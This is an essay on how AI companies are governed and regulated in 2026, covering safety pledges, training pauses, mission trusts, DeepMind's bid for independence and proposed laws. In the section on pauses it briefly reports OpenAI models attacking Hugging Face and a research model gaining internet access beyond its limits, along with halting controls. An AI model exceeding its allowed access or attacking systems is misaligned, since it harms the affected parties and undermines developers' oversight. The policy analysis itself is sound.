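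The company did not lower any existing safeguard. It promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a detailed list of nonbinding safety goals. It also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

The revision had no direct cost, because it removed a promise that might have become very expensive to keep. Competition prompted it, rather than an accident or a discovery about risk. GovAI's first reaction was "rather negative", and one of the Index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

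In Anthropic's defence, the old promise was weaker than it sounded. Stelling and colleagues point out that the previous version already let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had created the same danger without them. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause. A company that no longer expects to keep a promise also serves the public by saying so, though keeping the promise would have served the public better.

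The policy then in force required Anthropic's board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy. The public does not know what the trustees advised, or whether they helped to design the new reports. The trust did not prevent the change, which came in the same month that the trust gained the right to elect a majority of directors, but the trustees may have agreed with the change. Someone who believes that the public is safer when Anthropic leads can favour a weaker promise for the sake of the mission, and an investor can favour it for the sake of profit.

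### The pauses and the delay

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also made decisions that slowed their own work. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to Axios. The company had disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

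Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model without such an accident. Dario Amodei announced on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had put it off by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend) and would continue smaller-scale research.

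The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If OpenAI's 11-day pause had a proportional effect, it postponed them by less than a day. This comparison is rough because the two companies stopped different kinds of work. A pause can also make a model safer without postponing dangerous capabilities, if staff use the time to fix a fault.

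Nobody outside the companies can reliably estimate what these decisions cost, but Anthropic's supply contracts suggest an upper limit for its computing costs. Under those contracts, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, or about $8.2 billion every six weeks. Anthropic can use most of that capacity to serve customers and run smaller experiments, so the delay should waste only a fraction of it. The larger cost may come later, if a competitor releases a better model first.

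| Decision in 2026 | Trigger | Main cost | Public sign of a guardian's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Not stated; followed the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks of some training | Safety committee was due to oversee the inquiry into the attack |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model's access to the internet | 11 days of its most advanced work | None |
| Anthropic's delay | No incident | At least six weeks before pretraining | None |
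| Google's exit from a drone contest | Internal ethics review | The chance of a share in $100 million | It has no guardian |

Google DeepMind is not known to have paused its training in 2026. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic said they would support an industry-wide pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each of these offers would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on terms that others could verify. A company that makes such an offer gives up nothing until everyone else accepts it. Google did give something up when it withdrew from the Pentagon's drone contest in February, but the withdrawal did not slow the development of more capable models.

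The two developers known to have stopped work on their most advanced models are therefore the two with guardians, which counts in favour of mission structures. OpenAI's pauses are the weaker evidence, because an ordinary company would also have good reason to stop after losing control of its models. Developers that have had no such accident, or have not disclosed one, have less reason to pause.

Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence because no incident forced it. The company announced it 11 days after its shares began trading, when an ordinary listed company might have found the same decision harder to defend. But the announcement came from its chief executive, and the founders' votes protect the company from impatient investors whether or not the trustees are involved. The delay could also have a commercial motive, since better security makes models harder for competitors to steal.

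### DeepMind's search for independence

DeepMind's founders had also wanted someone other than the owner to control their most powerful technology. Hal Hodson reported in the magazine *1843* in 2019 that, before Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, the founders obtained an agreement that an ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence they built. Google never published the names of the board's members.

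DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had considered a form used by nonprofits because they believed no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. Two years later it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

DeepMind's founders had little leverage when they asked Google to give up power, because Google already owned the company and paid for its losses, which were £477 million in 2019 alone. OpenAI and Anthropic had set their rules before their largest investors arrived, so those investors had to accept the rules to invest.

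In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of independent reviewers to examine its projects with British hospitals, and the panel published critical annual reports. The panel ended two years later when Google took over the health team, and its members had no power to keep it going.

The lack of a guardian still shows in how Google DeepMind makes decisions. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body, if any, could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. Stelling and colleagues gave DeepMind 12% for risk governance, against 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI. Yet DeepMind's grades in the rest of the Index are almost as good as OpenAI's. Its founders did not get the structure they wanted, but the laboratory kept many of the researchers and much of the interest in safety that had led the founders to seek it.

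### How little six companies can prove

Suppose that three of six companies had mission structures, and that those three took the top three places in a rating. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so if structure made no difference, this result would occur by chance one time in 20. That is the usual threshold for statistical significance, which means even a perfect result would barely qualify with so few companies.

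The real case is weaker, because only two of the six leading developers have guardians. There are 15 ways to choose two from six, so the chance that those two take the top two places by luck is 1 in 15. Anthropic and OpenAI are also not independent examples, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and shared much of its early thinking about safety. If the two count as one developer among five, the chance that it comes first by luck is 1 in 5.

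Using several ratings does not solve this problem, because they assess the same companies and often the same documents. Adding more companies makes a chance result less likely. Among the 12 that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chance that two particular companies would take the top two places by luck is only 1 in 66. But many of the added companies, such as Cohere and Naver, are much smaller, so they differ from Anthropic and OpenAI in far more than their structure.

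Factors other than luck or mission structure could also explain differences in the companies' conduct. Founders who worry about AI are more likely both to create a mission structure and to run careful tests, so their beliefs may explain both. Researchers with the same worries prefer to work for such founders and would press for caution under any legal form. The companies also sell to different markets, some of which reward caution more than others.

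Google DeepMind helps to separate these explanations, because it had worried founders and researchers but no guardian. Its score in the Index is close to OpenAI's and far above Meta's, which suggests that beliefs and staff explain much of the difference. But on written frameworks, DeepMind scores level with Meta once governance is left out, which suggests that structure matters there. One possible reason is that DeepMind's researchers can run tests and publish papers largely on their own initiative, but need Google's consent to bind the company to a rule. If so, a mission structure may affect a company's formal commitments more than the quality of its research.

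Comparing companies could also understate what a mission structure achieves. Anthropic credits its first scaling policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. If that is right, some of DeepMind's good marks are due to Anthropic's example, which narrowed the gap between the two companies. Other companies could now also copy Anthropic's weaker promise about pausing.

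Following one company over time would avoid some of these problems, but there is little evidence yet. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in December 2025, soon after its restructuring, to C in the next edition. Between the two editions, however, the institute added indicators for military use and safety incidents and brought in a new reviewer. Anthropic's grade stayed at C+, but its trust had held the right to elect a board majority for only about four months when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

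A public case of a guardian stopping a release that the chief executive wanted would be much better evidence than another set of grades. The closest known examples are the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested. According to Kolter, the company did not resist them.

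## Rules that follow from the conflict

AI companies designed most of their own safeguards and can weaken many of them without outside approval. Binding rules could protect the public better, but they have to guard against both companies that put profit ahead of the public and states that use their authority over AI to gain power. Most reformers concentrate on one of these risks, and a proposal that reduces it may make the other worse.

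### Rules inside companies

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), the law professors Fan and Nguyen argue that states should amend their corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. They think the departure of several safety researchers from OpenAI in 2024 suggests that its combination of nonprofit and company is ineffective. The committee would consist of three independent directors with expertise in AI safety. It would keep up with the risks of the company's models, recommend internal safety rules to the full board and require regular audits, much as an audit committee oversees a listed company's accounts. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would cost startups money they need for growth, but think the danger justifies the expense.

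Such a committee would put at least three people who understand the technology on every board. But it would only make recommendations, and shareholders would still elect most boards. If a $50 million safety test saved the company only $20 million, the committee could recommend the test and the other directors could refuse to pay for it. OpenAI's safety committee already has more power, because it can halt a release. Fan and Nguyen also suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could publish a list of candidates, but it represents startup investors, which makes it an odd source of directors who may have to resist investors. Companies could also easily escape a rule that applied only in Delaware by moving their legal home to another state.

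Another reform would fill the boards of mission guardians with people who have no role at the company. The attorneys general asked for a little of this in their agreement with OpenAI, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board. If a law required a majority without company roles, four of those nine would have to leave the company's board. The Foundation could then judge a release that most of its directors had not already approved as company directors. But the new majority would know less about the company's work, so the Foundation would need its own expert staff. Neither this reform nor the safety committee would do much to restrain the state.

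Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. The coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to pause OpenAI's share listing, or attach conditions to it, until the company explains how control by a charity could affect investors. It complains, among other things, that the Foundation has sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term the company's articles of incorporation do not define. The SEC, however, has proposed requiring less disclosure from companies that list at higher valuations.

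Disclosure rules can make companies publish documents that public criticism does not. Critics had asked for years to see the terms of Anthropic's trust, and the company published them when it filed for its listing. But securities law mainly concerns risks to investors' money, and a safety committee that may halt a profitable model is one of those risks. A fuller warning might lead investors to press for a weaker committee. The request to pause the listing also raises a risk of political pressure, because the president appoints the SEC's commissioners and a company waiting to raise billions of dollars has good reason not to offend the president. A disclosure rule that applied equally to every company would carry less of that risk.

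### Charity oversight by the states

State attorneys general can enforce a charity's purpose under existing law, and in 2025 two of them used that power to keep OpenAI under its Foundation's control. California's attorney general has since confirmed to EyesOnOpenAI that an investigation of the company is under way. Neither the company nor the president can dismiss these officials, so their oversight is one of the few ways to check a company without adding to the federal government's power.

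However, it covers only charities and the companies they control, which leaves out Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. A state could extend it by letting its attorney general enforce the stated purpose of any public benefit corporation, which only shareholders can do now. That would give the public a representative in court. But it would also let an elected politician argue about what "humanity's long-term benefit" requires of a company whose products he or she may dislike, so courts would have to limit this power narrowly.

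### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei has made the most detailed proposal for federal regulation to come from a leading AI company. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside companies with an employee's access, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and control over the general pace of development. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. He opposes a general pause, which he thinks would be impossible to achieve and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

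This plan would do more to restrain a company that puts profit first than any rule inside the company. Its directors would no longer have the final say on how to balance profit and safety, and every competitor would have to meet the same standard, so a careful company would lose less business to a careless one. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they have complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and adds that liability is vital but insufficient on its own. OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 was weaker because, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out, the government evaluator it described could not block a model.

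David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that outside testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses that adapt many small models for their own use would have to pay repeatedly. Fixed costs do weigh more on smaller companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of it on the rules, while a startup with $40 million in revenue spends half.

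The obvious answer is to exempt small developers, but then the dispute is over where to draw the line. An earlier bill that Anthropic drafted would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Sacks replied that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A fixed threshold does become stricter as computing gets cheaper. Suppose that training a model of that size costs $20 million today and the price halves every two years. In six years it would cost $2.5 million, which many startups could afford. Congress could let an agency raise the threshold, but then officials would decide which companies the law covered. Exempting small models also carries a risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

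Sacks's charge is weaker against the rest of the plan, because the waiting period and the power to block training would fall mainly on the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic. But some supporters of regulation are also suspicious of Anthropic's motives. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, an article for the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

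### How narrow should a blocking power be?

The draft bill shows how hard it is to restrain companies and the state at once. *Politico* obtained it in October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

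These limits would make it harder for an administration to block a model out of spite, but also harder to stop a dangerous one. Safety advocates objected to the second effect, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A model might be plainly unsafe for months before anyone could prove that a disaster was imminent. Evaluators who want to be hired again would also hesitate to report an unsafe model, even if no single payment depended on the result. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but by November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas.

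Even a narrow power to block models could be dangerous in the hands of an administration that punishes critics. A federal court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism in early 2026. Almost any leading model that is good at finding software flaws could foreseeably contribute to a cyberattack costing $1 billion. If judges read "imminent" broadly, the law would cover every leading developer, and officials could choose which one to stop. The appeals court that upheld Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain interpreted a different security law just as broadly and deferred to the secretary's judgement.

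The threat of a block might work without any order. Anthropic's computing contracts cost it roughly $194 million a day, so about $17 billion would fall due during a 90-day block on its next model. Its existing models would still earn money, but a company in that position might drop a contract term or a public criticism to avoid the risk, and no judge could review a concession made in private.

It also matters what happens when the government does nothing. In June 2026 Amodei compared advanced AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can use it. Requiring approval before a model's release protects better against a reckless company, because a dangerous model stays unreleased until somebody has checked it. But it also lets vindictive officials punish a company by taking a long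 time. If the company may release a model unless the government blocks it, officials have to issue an order and give reasons that a court can examine, which makes it harder for them to punish a company out of spite.

Congress could reduce the risk of abuse without giving up the power. It could require Commerce to publish the evaluators' findings, apply the same test to every model of similar ability, and ignore a company's politics and contract terms. An order could expire after 30 days unless a judge examined the evidence afresh and extended it. Court review would carry its own risk, since a judge who did not understand the technology might allow a dangerous model to be released. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warned in June against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power", but a company's framework does not bind officials.

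Some critics think no conditions would make the most ambitious bills acceptable. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that the bill envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. If superintelligent AI would be as dangerous as the bill's title implies, a company's freedom to build it is a poor safeguard against the state. But to enforce such a ban, a government would have to watch large computing centres closely, and it could use what it learned for other purposes.

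### Rules that bind the state

Sanders and Schneier concluded from the Pentagon dispute that if the public finds military surveillance or autonomous weapons unacceptable, it should ban them by law instead of hoping that a supplier will refuse. Even if every large AI company had refused, the Pentagon would still have had AI, because it had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, which it can run without the developers' continuing consent.

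*The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case* (Huddleston, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, suggests four limits on surveillance. First, Congress would define what agencies may do with the data they hold. Second, it would stop agencies buying bulk data from commercial brokers that they could not otherwise obtain. Third, it would reform Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a programme for collecting foreigners' communications that Huddleston fears the government could extend to Americans. Fourth, it would require agencies to get suitable approval, such as a warrant, before using AI tools to investigate people. A 2002 law offers a model for the first limit, since it forbids agencies to disclose data collected for statistics in a form that identifies someone without that person's consent.

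Huddleston wants a narrow rule for weapons that requires an accountable human to be involved in the decision to use lethal force. A ban on all military AI would also prevent harmless uses, such as detecting security breaches. Congress took a similar approach in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which included language to preserve "meaningful human control" over nuclear launches.

Laws like these would make the "any lawful use" term much less important. Once Congress forbids a practice, a contract that allows all lawful uses no longer allows it, and the department could not escape the limit by switching suppliers, for example from Anthropic to xAI. But a law against secret surveillance is hard to enforce, as the telephone companies' secret cooperation after 2001 showed. Limits on AI surveillance would need someone with access to classified records who could report violations to Congress,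 and a remedy for the people affected.

Sanders and Schneier also call for stronger legal protections in government purchasing but do not detail them. The Anthropic rulings suggest some. Congress could state that a supplier's openly declared restrictions are not sabotage, require that, except in an emergency, a supplier get notice and a chance to reply before being excluded, and bar the official negotiating a contract from also writing the risk assessment. The department could still buy elsewhere, but it could not use a security label to frighten away the supplier's other customers.

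This protection could make a profit-seeking company harder to control. If the government refused to buy from a developer that failed a safety test, the developer might claim in court that the real reason was its politics, and so delay the decision. A well-drafted law would protect a supplier from punishment for its speech but give it no right to a contract. Even so, such a law would give some bargaining power to a company with no intention of protecting anyone.

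### Prospects in Congress

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of both houses had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI by September 2026. Few made much progress. On November 30, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described federal AI legislation as largely stalled. The leading developers had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace. Amodei has endorsed three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, as ways of restraining China, but they would not settle how the US government should treat its own AI companies.

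Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both houses, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Limits on military AI may have their best chance inside the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. When Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him.

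### Changing who owns AI

Public ownership would remove the profit motive from at least some AI. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) defines public AI as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. It could be a public chatbot that competes with private ones, a national agency, or something like a library that helps people use different models. Officials who build AI would learn things that regulators who only read companies' reports would miss. Citizens could also influence the models through hearings or votes.

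Vincent and colleagues think the biggest risk is that a public model might not be good enough for anyone to use. Anthropic's computing contracts for one year cost nearly three times NASA's annual budget, so matching the leading developers would take an enormous government programme. A government could spend far less by adapting existing open models, but it would then have less influence over the most dangerous models. Either way, private developers could carry on as before, so public AI does little to stop a reckless company unless regulators use what they learn from it.

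Public AI could also remove a check on the state. A defence department with its own advanced model would not need a supplier's consent to use it for surveillance or weapons. A popular public chatbot would hold millions of private conversations, which other agencies might want to read. A network of public libraries and universities would be a safer operator than a single national agency, particularly if Congress first restricted what agencies may do with one another's data.

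O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, object to the economic system as a whole. They belong to the post-growth school, which rejects economic growth as a goal for rich countries. They argue that competition, profit and speed push developers away from safety, and they propose governance and business reforms that would treat AI as a commons, a resource that is shared and governed collectively. Converting AI companies into nonprofits would be one way to attempt this. The nondistribution constraint would give the people in charge less reason to cut corners, but a converted company would still depend on its staff and suppliers, as OpenAI's nonprofit board did in 2023.

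Converting OpenAI into a nonprofit would mean buying out every shareholder except the Foundation. At the company's valuation of $852 billion, that would cost about $630 billion if the Foundation still owned 26%. Donors could not pay that much, and the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners whose property it takes. The new nonprofit would then need billions more every year for computing. A government that could force companies to convert could also use that power to threaten any company that defied it.

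### Why the remedies conflict

| Proposal | Company that puts profit first | State that seeks power |
|---|---|---|
| Safety committee on the board | Helps slightly, because it can only advise | Little effect |
| Independent directors for mission guardians | Helps if they have expert staff | Little effect |
| Fuller disclosure to the SEC | Helps outsiders, but may turn investors against safeguards | Worse if officials can hold up one company's listing |
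| Charity oversight by attorneys general | Helps at OpenAI only | Keeps some authority outside Washington |
| Outside testing | Helps if evaluators do not need the company's business | Little effect unless officials choose the evaluators |
| Power to block a model | Helps most | Worse without strict court review |
| Limits on surveillance and weapons | Little effect | Helps if someone can enforce them in secret programmes |
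| Protection from retaliation | Slightly worse, because suppliers gain bargaining power | Helps |
| Public AI | Helps slightly by offering an alternative | Worse if the state no longer needs willing suppliers |
| Conversion to nonprofits | Helps if staff and suppliers accept it | Worse if the state can force it |

Several proposals reduce the danger from reckless companies but increase the danger from abusive officials, or the reverse, because they change who has the final say. Somebody outside a reckless company must be able to overrule its managers, and under most of these proposals that person is a government official. But managers must also be able to refuse an abusive official's orders. The law cannot give that freedom only to conscientious companies, because nobody can reliably identify them in advance, and it cannot limit the power to overrule managers to honest administrations either.

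Fixed rules avoid some of this conflict. A ban on buying Americans' data in bulk leaves the department and its supplier little to decide. But fixed rules become outdated quickly when the technology changes every few months, as the computing threshold shows, and updating them gives officials discretion again. For dangers that Congress cannot define in advance, it would have to divide the decision among evaluators who find the risk, officials who issue the order and judges who can cancel it.

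If Congress created the power to block models before it passed protections against retaliation, companies would have no such protection if the government used the new power to punish them. Putting both in one law would avoid that gap and might attract votes from people who fear companies as well as people who fear the state. But that law would be harder to get signed, because the president would have to accept limits on the executive branch as well as regulation of the industry.
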